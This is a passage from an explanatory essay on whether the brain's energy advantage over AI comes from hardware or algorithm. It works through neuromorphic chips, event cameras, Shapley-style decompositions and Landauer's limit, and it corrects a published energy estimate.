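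For networks that have not yet run on a chip, NeuroBench counts operations instead. Barba Roque and Cruz (2025) want to put such networks in an implant that detects epileptic seizures. Their paper, *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables*, reviewed this and 12 other energy measures. It found that operation counts are easy to calculate but don't reliably predict energy use, which depends heavily on the hardware. Measuring energy on a chip is reliable, but few developers have access to one.

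### Estimates that nobody has measured

This gap encourages researchers to estimate energy savings, and *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* shows how much memory access can reduce those estimates. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that a spiking version of the attention block in GPT-2 uses 85% less energy than the original. For the largest version of GPT-2, the estimate falls to 65%, because larger models need more time steps and the break-even point for spikes depends on the number of steps.

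Tang (2026), in *NEXUS*, makes the much larger claim that spiking neurons can reproduce an ordinary language model's arithmetic almost exactly and use 58 times less energy than a GPU. The method uses neurons as logic gates. A neuron with a threshold of 1.5 fires only if both of its inputs do, so it works as an AND gate, and one with a threshold of 0.5 works as an OR gate. About 4,000 such neurons can multiply two 32-bit numbers.

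Tang tested the arithmetic in simulation on GPUs and did not run it on a neuromorphic chip to measure its energy. The energy figure comes from multiplying the expected number of spikes by 23.6 picojoules, Intel's published figure for one synaptic operation on the first Loihi. For one block of a small transformer, the count is 30.7 million spikes per token, so the calculation is

**30.7 × 10⁶ × 23.6 × 10⁻¹² joules ≈ 724 × 10⁻⁶ joules**

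The spiking version's energy for the block comes to 724 microjoules, but the paper gives 724 nanojoules, a thousand times less. The paper's table of components points to the same error, since it lists less energy for a circuit of 3,348 neurons that adds 32-bit numbers (0.040 nanojoules) than for a circuit of 13 neurons that adds single bits (0.153 nanojoules). The GPU uses 42 microjoules for the block, so with the units corrected, the spiking version would use about 17 times as much energy.

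One would expect a loss from this design because it builds a digital multiplier out of simulated neurons, which the chip in turn builds out of digital circuits. About half of the bits in an ordinary number are ones, so about half of the possible spikes occur, leaving little inactivity for an event-driven chip to exploit. The accuracy claim can still be correct, but the design doesn't save energy.

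### Which features transferred

Placing memory beside computation has the best evidence of transferring to silicon. NorthPole beat GPUs with more advanced transistors, and IBM credits its on-chip memory for most of the lead. However, IBM made the measurements, and the lead shrinks to about twofold against a GPU that processes many requests at once. Google had already saved energy in a similar way with its TPU, so the evidence doesn't rest on NorthPole alone. Low precision has transferred so completely that GPUs now use it too.

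Event-driven operation transfers to silicon when activity is sparse and the network is small or naturally intermittent. Experiments on spoken keywords, sparse image coding and control tasks all support this, though none held everything else constant. On-chip learning has worked on Loihi 2, but how much energy it saves compared with a well-matched baseline is unknown.

The evidence is weakest for one-bit spikes, since none of these studies shows that they save energy on silicon by themselves. Intel let spikes on Loihi 2 carry numbers, and IBM got its best results with a successor to its spiking chip that uses no spikes.

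A null result like this one is hard to interpret. It could mean that spikes save energy only in living tissue, or that they evolved to solve a problem that wires don't have. A small voltage fades within a few millimetres along a nerve fibre, so a long fibre has to regenerate the signal as it goes, and all-or-nothing pulses survive this better than graded ones. A metal wire can carry a number across a chip directly. If spikes evolved for this reason, they compensate for a weakness of nerve fibres and contribute nothing to the brain's advantage over silicon.

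Poor engineering can also produce a null result. GPUs have had decades of investment in software, and reorganising programs alone cut the first SpiNNaker's energy use tenfold in a year. Yousefzadeh cites several cases in which ordinary processors with better software overtook specialised chips. A feature may also save energy only in combination with others. For example, event-driven circuits save no energy when the network is dense. A chip's failure to save energy therefore shows at most that one implementation did not save energy with one algorithm.

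A chip that saves energy by copying the brain proves that the saving doesn't require tissue, but the chip may not have captured all of it. Silicon can now keep weights close to where they are used, as the brain does, but it doesn't yet store them as densely. NorthPole's 224 megabytes of memory need about 11 billion transistors at six per bit, which is half of the chip. That memory sits beside the multipliers, whereas a synapse both stores a weight and multiplies by it. At 4 bits each, the weights for 100 trillion synapses, the low estimate for one brain, would fill the core memory of about 260,000 NorthPole chips, which would draw 11 megawatts at 42 watts a card. Those chips would run far faster than a brain, so the wattage overstates the difference in efficiency, but holding the weights would take the same number of chips at any speed.

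## Event-based sensors as a test of transfer to silicon

Event-driven processors save the most energy when few signals arrive, so their savings depend heavily on the sensor that feeds them. An ordinary video camera suits them badly because it sends the brightness of every pixel in every frame, even if nothing in the scene has moved. The eye removes much of this repetition before sending signals to the brain. Engineers have copied that strategy in silicon since the 1980s, and companies now sell chips that use it.

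### The silicon retina

Mead traces the idea to Ernst Mach, who described in 1868 how the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, responds to differences in light. How bright a point looks depends on how much its light differs from the average of the points around it, with the nearest points counting most. The edge of a door therefore produces a much stronger signal than an evenly lit wall, which produces almost none.

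Misha Mahowald, a graduate student who worked with Mead, built this calculation into a chip. A network of resistors links each pixel to its six neighbours. Current spreads through the resistors until the voltage at each point settles at a weighted average of the light nearby, and each pixel outputs the difference between its own light reading and that average. The network takes time to charge, so its voltage lags behind the light and the output also responds to changes over time. Mead describes the network as a prediction that each pixel will match its surroundings and its recent past, and the chip passes on only the errors in that prediction.

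Mead estimated that such chips used 10,000 times less energy per operation than a digital design made with the same process, but 100,000 times more than the brain. With corrected figures for the brain's synaptic events, they used 50 to 500 times more than the brain. The estimate counts the operations a digital chip would need to get the same result, which favours a circuit that can do only one thing.

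Variation between transistors was a serious problem and made Mahowald's chip produce a random pattern under uniform light. Mead's group reduced the effect by using ultraviolet light to adjust a stored charge in each pixel. According to *Event-based Vision* (Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues, 2019), the early boards also needed careful adjustment by hand, and the pixels were too large for practical use. Event cameras did not go on sale until 2008.

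### How an event pixel works

A modern event pixel drops the comparison with its neighbours and compares the light only with its own past. It converts the light into a voltage proportional to the logarithm of the intensity, and stores the value it had when it last sent a signal. It then watches for a difference of a fixed size:

**log(light now) − log(light at last event) = +C or −C**

When the difference reaches the threshold C, the pixel sends an event and stores the new value. The event contains the pixel's position, the time to within a microsecond, and one bit indicating whether the pixel became brighter or darker.

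Suppose the threshold is a change by a factor of 1.25 and the light at the last event measured 100 units. The pixel sends nothing until the light reaches 125 or falls to 80. At 125 it sends a "brighter" event, and the next one comes at about 156. If the pixel is viewing a desk and a white page four times as bright moves into its view, it sends six events. It would also send six under a much weaker lamp, since both surfaces dim by the same factor, though the pixel reacts more slowly in dim light.

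In steady light, events come almost entirely from moving edges. An edge produces the most events when it moves perpendicular to its length and none when it moves parallel to it. A lower threshold would catch fainter edges, but Gallego and colleagues warn that setting it too low causes many false events from noise and from pixels that are more sensitive than others.

### Beside an ordinary camera

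The table compares ordinary frame cameras with a 1280 by 720 pixel sensor that Sony and the French company Prophesee developed. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and dimmest light a sensor can handle, and each 20 decibels (dB) is a factor of ten.

| | Event sensor | Frame camera |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a change registers | Under 0.1 ms in bright indoor light, under 1 ms in dim light | Up to 22 to 33 ms at 30 to 45 frames a second |
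| Dynamic range | Over 86 dB in guaranteed conditions, over 120 dB at the extremes | 60 to 90 dB |
| Data rate | Rises with movement | Fixed |

The event sensor's figures come from Prophesee's *IMX636 AAMR C Product Brief 2024* (2024). The sensor's 120 dB dynamic range, a ratio of a million to one, includes light so dim that only half the pixels respond to full contrast, and Prophesee doesn't guarantee performance there. The guaranteed 86 dB is within the range that *E-CHUM* (2025), on using event cameras to monitor people in cities, gives for good frame cameras. Delays can also be longer outside the laboratory, up to a few milliseconds according to *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor* (2025).

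An event-based sensor's power use depends less on the scene than people often suggest. According to Sony's 2020 figures, reproduced in Sony Addict's *Sony Stacked Event-Based Vision Sensor* (2020), an earlier sensor of the same size uses 32 milliwatts at 100,000 events a second and 73 milliwatts at 300 million. Power rises only 2.3-fold while activity rises 3,000-fold, because almost all of the 32 milliwatts goes to keeping the sensor running and each event adds only 137 picojoules.

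Smaller sensors come closer to using power only when something happens. Prophesee's *GENX320ES Product Brief 2023* (2023) lists the power use of a 320-by-320-pixel sensor as 36 microwatts in its lowest-power mode, 3 milliwatts at 100,000 events a second and 22.8 milliwatts at 10 million. The last figure includes the power used by a faster connection.

### Where the data saving disappears

A simple calculation shows when an event sensor sends less data than a frame camera. A frame camera with 1280 by 720 pixels, 8 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second sends 221 megabits a second, before any compression, whatever it is looking at. If each event takes 32 bits, the two sensors send equal amounts when

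**events per pixel per second = 30 × 8 ÷ 32 = 7.5**

Sensor noise produces some events even when the scene is still. Gallego and colleagues list noise rates of 0.03 to 0.2 events per pixel per second for various sensors, and the table below uses 0.1. The table also assumes that a moving view has an edge every 50 pixels and that each edge triggers two events as it passes.

| Scene | Events per pixel per second | Event sensor (megabits a second) | Compared with the frame camera |
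|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 0.1 | 3 | 75 times less |
| An object filling 5% of the view crosses at 500 pixels a second | 1.1 | 32 | 7 times less |
| The camera turns slowly, at 100 pixels a second | 4.1 | 121 | 1.8 times less |
| The camera turns quickly, at 500 pixels a second | 20.1 | 593 | 2.7 times more |

The saving disappears once the view moves faster than about 185 pixels a second, a speed at which an edge takes seven seconds to cross the picture. A camera fixed to a wall stays well below this limit, but one on a drone or a car often exceeds it.

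LUCID, a camera maker, advertises "10 to 1000x less data" than ordinary sensors. With these assumptions, noise alone limits the saving to 75-fold in a completely still room. A 1,000-fold saving is possible only against a much faster frame camera. That comparison can be fair for tasks that need precise timing, because events record when each change happened. An object moving at 500 pixels a second travels 17 pixels between frames at 30 frames a second. A frame camera that sampled 1,000 times a second would follow it more closely but send 7.4 gigabits a second, which is more than the event sensor sends even on a moving car.

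### Seeing between frames on the road

Driving is such a task. A camera that takes 20 frames a second records nothing for the 50 milliseconds between them, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 0.7 metres. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, paired a colour camera of that speed with an event camera and tested the pair on recorded drives. One network finds cars and pedestrians in each image. A second network starts from the first one's results and updates them as events arrive, recomputing only what each new event affects. Scaramuzza (2025) has compared the design to two pathways in the primate visual system, one carrying fast, coarse signals and the other slower, finer detail.

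The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how reliably and exactly a system locates objects. When the software kept its detections from the last image unchanged, the score fell by 10.8 points by the end of the gap. When it assumed that objects kept moving in a straight line, the score fell by 6.4 points. With events, the score ended 0.7 points higher than it began.

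The pair registered changes within 0.2 milliseconds, as a camera taking 5,000 frames a second would, and sent only 4% more data than a camera taking 45. Its 20 images a second equal 44% of the 45-frame camera's data, so the events equal another 60%. On a moving car, the events therefore took up more data than the images they supplemented.

Gehrig and Scaramuzza present the system as a way to spot a pedestrian who suddenly appears, but their scores between frames exclude objects that appeared or disappeared during the gap. They show some of these cases only as examples. The 0.2 milliseconds covers only sensing, not the time to move the data or compute a result, and no car acted on the detections.

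Engineers continue to combine event and frame cameras. *EPCNet* describes such a pair as an "artificial fovea", after the small central area of the retina that sees fine detail. *Hybrid Event–Frame Sensing for Human-Perceptual Imaging and Machine Vision* says that frame sensors remain dominant for both human viewing and machine perception. Frame sensors record colour, texture and stationary objects, which event sensors largely miss.

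### Packing events back into frames

Most vision software takes a complete grid of numbers as input, so engineers often count the events at each pixel over a short period and treat the result as an image. Gallego and colleagues note that this works with existing networks and is easy to interpret, but that it blurs the timing and can discard the sparsity. In the still scene above, a thirtieth of a second contains about 3,000 events, so at least 99.6% of the grid's 921,600 pixels are zero. A dense network still does the same arithmetic as it would for a busy street.

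The driving study shows how hard it is to avoid this on a GPU. In tests on events alone, a dense network needed 4,712 million FLOPs to process one new event, because it had to rerun in full. Gehrig and Scaramuzza's smallest network needed 1.36 million, about 3,500 times fewer, but their method ran only 3.7 times faster than dense methods.

The operation count overstates the saving, since nobody would rerun a dense network for every event. A dense network that runs once per batch of more than about 3,500 events does less arithmetic than the small network that handles them one by one. GPUs are also inefficient at processing single events. On a laptop GPU, adding one event to the data structure took 0.3 milliseconds, while building the structure from 50,000 events at once took 1.75 milliseconds, or about 8,600 times less per event. Gehrig and Scaramuzza expect further speed gains to require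 different hardware, possibly chips built for spikes.

Most of the energy goes to processing the sensor's output. Gehrig and Scaramuzza estimate that their smallest network uses 1.93 microjoules per event, about 14,000 times the 137 picojoules that Sony's sensor uses to produce one. Their estimate includes arithmetic but not memory. A better sensor therefore saves little energy unless it also reduces the processor's work.

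### A sensor and a spiking processor on one chip

*Spike-based dynamic computing with asynchronous sensing-computing neuromorphic chip* (Yao, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes Speck, which combines a 128-by-128-pixel event sensor with a processor of 328,000 spiking neurons. The processor is event-driven and has no clock, so it uses only 0.42 milliwatts at rest, and the sensor uses 0.15 milliwatts.

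Keeping the sensor and processor on one chip avoids the energy of sending data between chips, which matters because the sensor can produce a lot of data. Yao and colleagues calculate that it produces 500 megabits a second if every pixel is active and 50 to 100 in typical use. An ordinary camera with the same resolution would send about 4 megabits a second at 30 frames a second.

Yao and colleagues trained a small spiking network to recognise hand gestures from recorded events, then ran it on Speck and on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a powerful desktop GPU. Speck's processor drew 3.8 milliwatts and the GPU drew 30,079 milliwatts, about 7,900 times as much. The network's accuracy was 90% on Speck and 92% on the GPU. The recordings came from another camera, so Speck's power figure excludes its own sensor.

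The GPU's idle power accounts for 30,000 of its 30,079 milliwatts. Above idle, it used only 23 times as much power as Speck. The GPU also finished each 540-millisecond recording in 28 milliseconds, so it could have served many cameras in turn. If Speck has to run for the whole recording, it uses about 2 millijoules per gesture and the GPU about 845, a ratio of roughly 400. Of the three ratios, 400 is probably the fairest for a busy GPU, but 7,900 is closer for a single doorbell or toy, where the GPU would be idle most of the time. As with SpiNNaker2's control tasks, a cheap microcontroller would be harder to beat there.

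Yao and colleagues also tested a change to the algorithm alone, adding a step that discards the less useful half of the input. On Speck, this cut power from 9.5 to 3.8 milliwatts and raised accuracy from 81% to 90%. On the GPU, it also cut the number of spikes by 60%, but power stayed the same to within a milliwatt. The power saving therefore depended on both the algorithm and the hardware.

### What the eye does that the camera doesn't

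Speck sends changes instead of pictures using ordinary transistors, so this doesn't require living tissue. This part of the eye's efficiency comes from its encoding rather than its hardware. But the encoding alone doesn't explain how little the eye sends, because eyes move several times a second and so face the same problem as a turning camera.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, roughly as many as the event sensor in the example has pixels. At the 10 bits a second per fibre used in the estimate of a child's visual experience, one eye sends about 10 megabits a second, a sixtieth of what the quickly turning sensor sends. The eye keeps this rate low partly by pooling signals. It has more than 100 million light-sensing cells, and outside the fovea many of them share each fibre. A person who needs more detail looks directly at the object. An event camera with equally sharp pixels everywhere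 cannot select detail this way, so it sends every edge in view to a processor that may need only a few of them.

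## Why the gap does not divide cleanly into hardware and algorithm

Yao and colleagues' change to their network's algorithm saved a lot of power on Speck but not on a GPU, so the measured effect of the algorithm depends on the hardware used to test it. The same problem arises when dividing the efficiency gap between brains and AI. To find how much the hardware contributes, we would have to change it and keep the algorithm, and the answer depends on which algorithm we keep.

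### Four combinations, two of them observed

Two algorithms and two kinds of hardware make four combinations. The table lists an invented figure for the energy each combination uses to do the same task equally well, with the living brain set at 1 unit. The AI algorithm includes its network architecture, and silicon means today's AI chips.

| | On neurons | On silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's algorithm | 1 | 100,000 |
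| AI algorithm | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Researchers can measure a brain running its own algorithm and an AI system running on chips, but they have only partial evidence about the brain's algorithm on silicon. The IPU simulation of cortex used 17,000 to 690,000 times as much energy per synaptic event as living tissue, which makes 100,000 a plausible figure for that combination. But the simulation leaves out learning and may include unnecessary detail, so the true figure could be far higher or lower.

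Nobody has run a language model on neurons, and estimates of the energy it would take can differ by more than 15 orders of magnitude. DeepSeek-V3 does about 37 billion multiplications for each token. If neurons could do each one with a single synaptic event, a token would take between about 0.001 and 0.01 joules. If a person did each one by hand in a minute, a token would take 70,000 years and 4 × 10¹³ joules. Neither estimate is realistic, because a single synapse is too noisy to multiply precisely, and a person doing arithmetic uses neurons very inefficiently, as the comparison with a calculator showed.

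### The order of the changes

The gap divides cleanly only if changing the hardware has the same effect on both algorithms:

**AI algorithm on silicon ÷ AI algorithm on neurons = brain's algorithm on silicon ÷ brain's algorithm on neurons**

In the invented table, the left side is 0.01 because silicon is 100 times more efficient than neurons at running the AI algorithm. The right side is 100,000 because silicon is 100,000 times less efficient at running the brain's algorithm. The interaction is the ratio between the two sides, a factor of 10 million.

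Suppose an engineer starts with the AI system on silicon, which uses 10,000 units, and turns it into a brain, which uses 1. The engineer can change the hardware first or the algorithm first. In the next table, a factor above 1 is a saving and a factor below 1 is a loss.

| Order | Saving credited to hardware | Saving credited to algorithm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
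| Algorithm first | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Average of the two orders | 32 | 316 | 10,000 |

If the hardware changes first, energy use rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and the new algorithm then brings it down to 1. If the algorithm changes first, energy use rises to 100,000, and the new hardware then brings it down to 1. Either way, the second change gets credit for more than the whole gap, and neither order is more correct.

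The last row uses the Shapley method from game theory, which divides a joint result among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Because the contributions here are factors, the average is the square root of their product. For hardware, this is the square root of 0.01 × 100,000, or about 32.

The averages multiply to the right total and treat hardware and algorithm alike, but it is hard to say what the 32 measures, because no change of hardware in the table saves a factor of 32. Moving the AI algorithm to neurons multiplies its energy use by 100, and moving the brain's algorithm there divides it by 100,000. The result also depends on whether we average factors or units of energy saved. With units, the same four entries give a loss of about 445,000 from hardware and a saving of about 455,000 from the algorithm, so hardware seems to waste energy.

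Calculating the Shapley average also requires all four entries, so the method can't make up for a missing measurement. Because the average is a square root, an error of 15 orders of magnitude in the energy needed to run AI on neurons would shift the hardware's share by 7.5 orders of magnitude.

The method is more useful for dividing progress within AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted an equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. The equation predicts a model's performance for any combination of size, training data and publication year, so it can fill in the missing entries. The paper then used Shapley averages to attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used the same method for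 image classifiers and mostly attributed 30 to 55% of the improvement to extra computation. Its results changed little on a different scale, unlike those in the invented example. But some of the predictions are extrapolations, and Ho and colleagues warn that their data contain no direct example of the 22,000-fold saving in computation that their trend implies.

### Why the hardware factor differs between algorithms

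One reason is that neurons and chips have different elementary operations. Fono and colleagues point out that spiking networks process events whenever they occur, while ordinary networks compute one layer after another. Spikes in continuous time make training on digital computers harder, so engineers usually divide time into steps. At each step, the computer slightly reduces every neuron's voltage to imitate the leak in a living cell. The cortical model needs about 770 million of these updates for every second simulated, compared with 960 million synaptic events. In living tissue, the voltage drifts back without a separate calculation because ions leak through the membrane, although the cell uses energy to pump them back.

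Placing memory beside the arithmetic also helps some algorithms more than others. Suppose an operation takes 1 unit of energy and fetching a number from separate memory takes 100, close to the ratio that Ororbia and Friston (2023) give in *Mortal Computation*. An algorithm that uses each number once needs 101 units per operation, while one that uses each number 100 times needs 2. If moving the memory cuts the fetch to 1 unit, the first algorithm's energy use falls about 50-fold and the second's only 2-fold. The benefit of sparse activity also depends on hardware, since the number of spikes at which a spiking network breaks even on energy changes once memory access is counted.

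Algorithms also differ in how much noise they tolerate. If a device gives a wrong result 1% of the time, a procedure that needs all 1,000 of its steps to be right succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A procedure that averages 1,000 noisy signals would reduce random variation about 32-fold. A noisy device that uses very little energy is therefore useful for the second procedure, but the first would need extra energy for error checking.

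Another difference is that the brain's power use barely changes with activity. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) suggest that the brain may save energy by using background processes that resemble rest well. On a GPU, such processes could run when the chip would otherwise be idle.

### Learning that works on only one machine

A network's weights can depend on the individual device it was trained on. Suppose a network needs to pass on a signal unchanged, but an analog component passes on only 80% of it. Training would settle on a weight of 1.25, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If an engineer copied that weight to a chip whose component passes on 120%, the output would be 1.5 times the signal, an error of 50%.

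Hinton calls this kind of computing mortal computation. It saves energy, but what one machine learns cannot be copied to another. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, reports that Hinton described learning that uses properties of the hardware that nobody knows in detail and that vary between machines. The learned weights are therefore useless once the machine fails. Digital chips avoid this because every copy runs the same instructions with the same results.

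*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains why engineers might accept the loss. Using a device's physics directly can take much less energy than simulating the same process digitally, but devices vary because manufacturing is imperfect. Brain-like learning rules can work around the variation. Ororbia and Friston add that hardware for mortal computation would also cost less to make. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much energy a working system would save.

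Whether mortal computation saves energy depends on how many copies someone needs. Suppose training a network takes 1,000 times less energy on a mortal chip than on a digital one. A company with 10,000 mortal chips would have to train each one separately, using ten times as much energy as a company that trained one digital network and copied it. A person has only one brain, so being unable to copy a trained network matters less.

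No one has measured the brain's algorithm running on silicon, and if the brain's computation is mortal, running it there may be impossible. Kleiner defines an immortal computation as one made up of reference operations that a whole class of machines can carry out, such as the instructions of a processor. All other computations are mortal, and Kleiner notes that Hinton's account of them allows two readings. They may be ordinary computations whose details no outside programmer knows, in which case an engineer who measured every synapse and its quirks could reproduce them on a chip. Or they may depend on physical properties that digital computation lacks, in which case no program would be an exact copy.

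The ordinary reading seems to fit the analog devices discussed so far, since researchers already simulate such devices, including their errors, on GPUs. Mortality also makes it harder to move what a system has learned than to move its learning rule. If anyone knew the brain's learning rule, an engineer could run it on a chip and let the chip learn its own weights.

### Algorithms selected by their hardware

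The brain's algorithm evolved on neurons, and researchers developed today's AI algorithms on GPUs, so both have had a chance to adapt to their own hardware. The mixed entries in the invented table are the largest because they pair an algorithm with hardware it never had to work on.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had developed most of the parts of deep neural networks, including backpropagation, by the end of the 1980s, but the networks took about three decades to gain wide acceptance. Ordinary processors handled the necessary matrix multiplications badly, while GPUs, designed for graphics, happened to do them well. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats.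 A year later, another paper reported solving the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, so a researcher can't easily tell whether the idea is weak or the chips are unsuitable. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Without a test, almost any failure could be blamed on the hardware, so the hardware lottery is more a reason to doubt comparisons between algorithms than evidence that a particular losing algorithm was better.

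Experiments on language models have measured a related effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design common before them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolate to about 77 times at the scale of leading models in 2017. The value of the algorithm therefore depends on how much computation the hardware supplies.

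Algorithmic improvements also interact. Multiplying the separate gains from switching to transformers and from later refinements would give a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold saving when they combined them.

The usual formula for AI progress leaves such effects out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes that formula as one in which capability equals the quality of algorithms times training computation. In the paper's extreme alternative, better algorithms raise capability only until their quality equals the amount of computation. With 10 units of computation, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. The paper suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because computation was growing. If so, hardware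 influenced both which algorithms people invented and how well they worked.

### How the limits of neurons shape the brain's algorithm

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, similarly distinguish biological details that limit which algorithms a brain can use from details that would support any algorithm. They compare this to a computer, where the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't favour one program over another, while a small memory rules some programs out. They argue that only a few biological limits have much influence on the algorithm, mainly that neurons can't fire at negative rates and have limited energy and space.

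Because firing rates cannot be negative, two codes that carry the same information can use different amounts of energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two unrelated quantities, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, it needs a baseline firing rate of 1 to keep its rate from falling below zero. The neurons could instead represent the sum and the difference of the quantities, each divided by √2 to keep the same spread. These mixtures can fall to −1.41, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.41. If energy use grows with the square of the firing rate, the mixed code uses 1.75 times as much energy. On a chip that can represent negative numbers, neither code needs a baseline, and both use the same energy by this measure.

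Energy limits can also change how a network solves a problem. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a network that has to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, while a third input also gives the answer. The network uses two units to read the third input when that signal is strong, but four units, one for each combination of the other two inputs, when it is weak. Whittington and Dorrell show that keeping energy use low leads to the same choices.

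When an efficient code arises from the limits of neurons, it is unclear whether to credit the brain's algorithm or its hardware. But the argument also suggests that engineers could move much of the algorithm to silicon by imposing the same limits when they train an artificial network. Many networks already have one of these limits, because their units never output negative numbers. Whittington and Dorrell guess that ion channels, spikes and the branches of neurons usually influence the algorithm less than these limits do. They also say their thesis is a long way from substantiated. Their article concentrates on how trained networks work rather than on how synapses learn, and the brain's energy advantage is largest in learning.

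### A test with every combination measured

Researchers have measured all four combinations for a problem unrelated to brains. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) studied programs that determine whether any choice of true and false values can make a logical formula true. They ran old and new programs on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019, giving each program up to 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems four of the programs solved.

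| Program | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Moving Grasp from the old computer to the new one adds 3 solved problems, and replacing it with MapleSat19 on the old computer adds 4. Making both changes adds 122. The Shapley method assigns 60.5 of these to hardware and 61.5 to the algorithm, although either change alone adds very few. With siege as the old program and Glucose as the new one, the new computer alone adds 56, the new program alone adds 69, and both together add 151. The size of the interaction therefore depends heavily on which programs represent the old and new algorithms.

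Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware, because new programs on the old computer did slightly better overall than old programs on the new one. But that comparison uses only the mixed combinations. For Grasp and MapleSat19, these solved 77 and 76 problems, and the comparison leaves out the 115 extra solved problems that appear only when both the program and the computer change. One plausible reason for this interaction is that some modern programs take advantage of processors that can execute many instructions in the time of one memory access. Counting solved problems also distorts the result, because no program can solve more than 200.

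### Google's energy per prompt

Some efficiency gains divide almost cleanly into separate factors. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the energy for a median text prompt to Gemini fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Their product is about 32, which matches the total within rounding.

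The division works because keeping machines busier saves about the same proportion of energy whichever model they run. If idle machines draw as much power as busy ones,

**energy per prompt = machine power × machine time per prompt ÷ share of time busy**

Suppose a machine draws 1,000 watts whether busy or idle, needs 2 seconds for a prompt, and is busy half the time, so each prompt takes 4,000 joules. Keeping the machine busy 70% of the time cuts that to 2,857 joules, a factor of 1.4. If a better model needs only 1 second, the same change cuts energy use from 2,000 joules to 1,429, again a factor of 1.4. If idle machines draw less power, the factor is still the same for both models, as long as idle time stays in proportion to busy time.

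Even this division is imperfect. Elsworth and colleagues say that smaller models let Google process more prompts at once without slowing replies, which keeps the hardware busier, so some of the 1.4 may belong to the models. The 23 would also include any change in the median prompt as people ask different questions from one year to the next. Elsworth and colleagues describe both improvements as software. They say that Google designs its models and TPUs together but give no separate factor for the chips, so the split doesn't show that gains from chips and models would separate equally well.

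### Rough bounds in powers of ten

A common reply is that an exact split isn't necessary. Fichte and colleagues accept that progress in hardware and algorithms can't be separated entirely, but think a careful experiment still supports some conclusions. For the brain, even knowing that hardware accounts for at least a factor of ten, or at most a factor of a thousand, would be useful.

This reply is right when the interaction is small. Changing the hardware first gives one bound on its contribution, changing it last gives the other, and the ratio between them is the interaction. For Google's models and machine use, the two bounds would be almost the same. In the invented table they are 0.01 and 100,000, so the hardware could make efficiency much worse or explain more than the whole gap. The interaction between the brain's algorithm and its hardware could be that large or far smaller, because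 it depends on how much energy AI would use if it ran on neurons, which is unknown.

Bounds are more useful when their fixed conditions are stated. Local learning can cut the operations in a training step on a digital chip by at most a factor of about three, and that limit doesn't depend on how neurons would run a language model. NorthPole's measured advantage over particular GPUs on a particular network is also sound. An engineer choosing a chip or a training method can rely on such figures for the combination tested. Multiplying them together to explain the brain's advantage assumes that each stays the same when everything else changes.

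## If the advantage lies in hardware: what it means for chips

Nobody can measure exactly how much of the brain's advantage comes from hardware, but forecasts about AI often assume that most of it does. The usual argument has three premises:

1. The brain saves energy mainly because living cells are a better material for computing than silicon.
2. Better software cannot make up the difference.
3. Energy use largely determines what AI costs.

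If all three are true, AI will stay expensive until chips improve. How cheap it eventually becomes then depends on how far chips are from their physical limits.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and an erased bit has only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder fall, so the disorder the bit loses has to go into its surroundings as heat. At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, the minimum is

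**1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit**

One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate that outputs 0. Three of the four possible input pairs produce a 0, so the inputs can't be worked out from the output. A reversible computer would get around the energy limit on erasing bits by keeping enough information to reconstruct its inputs. It would also need circuits that recover the energy of each signal instead of losing it as heat.

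Davidson and colleagues use Landauer's limit to estimate how far chips could improve. An 8-bit multiplication takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

**3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule**

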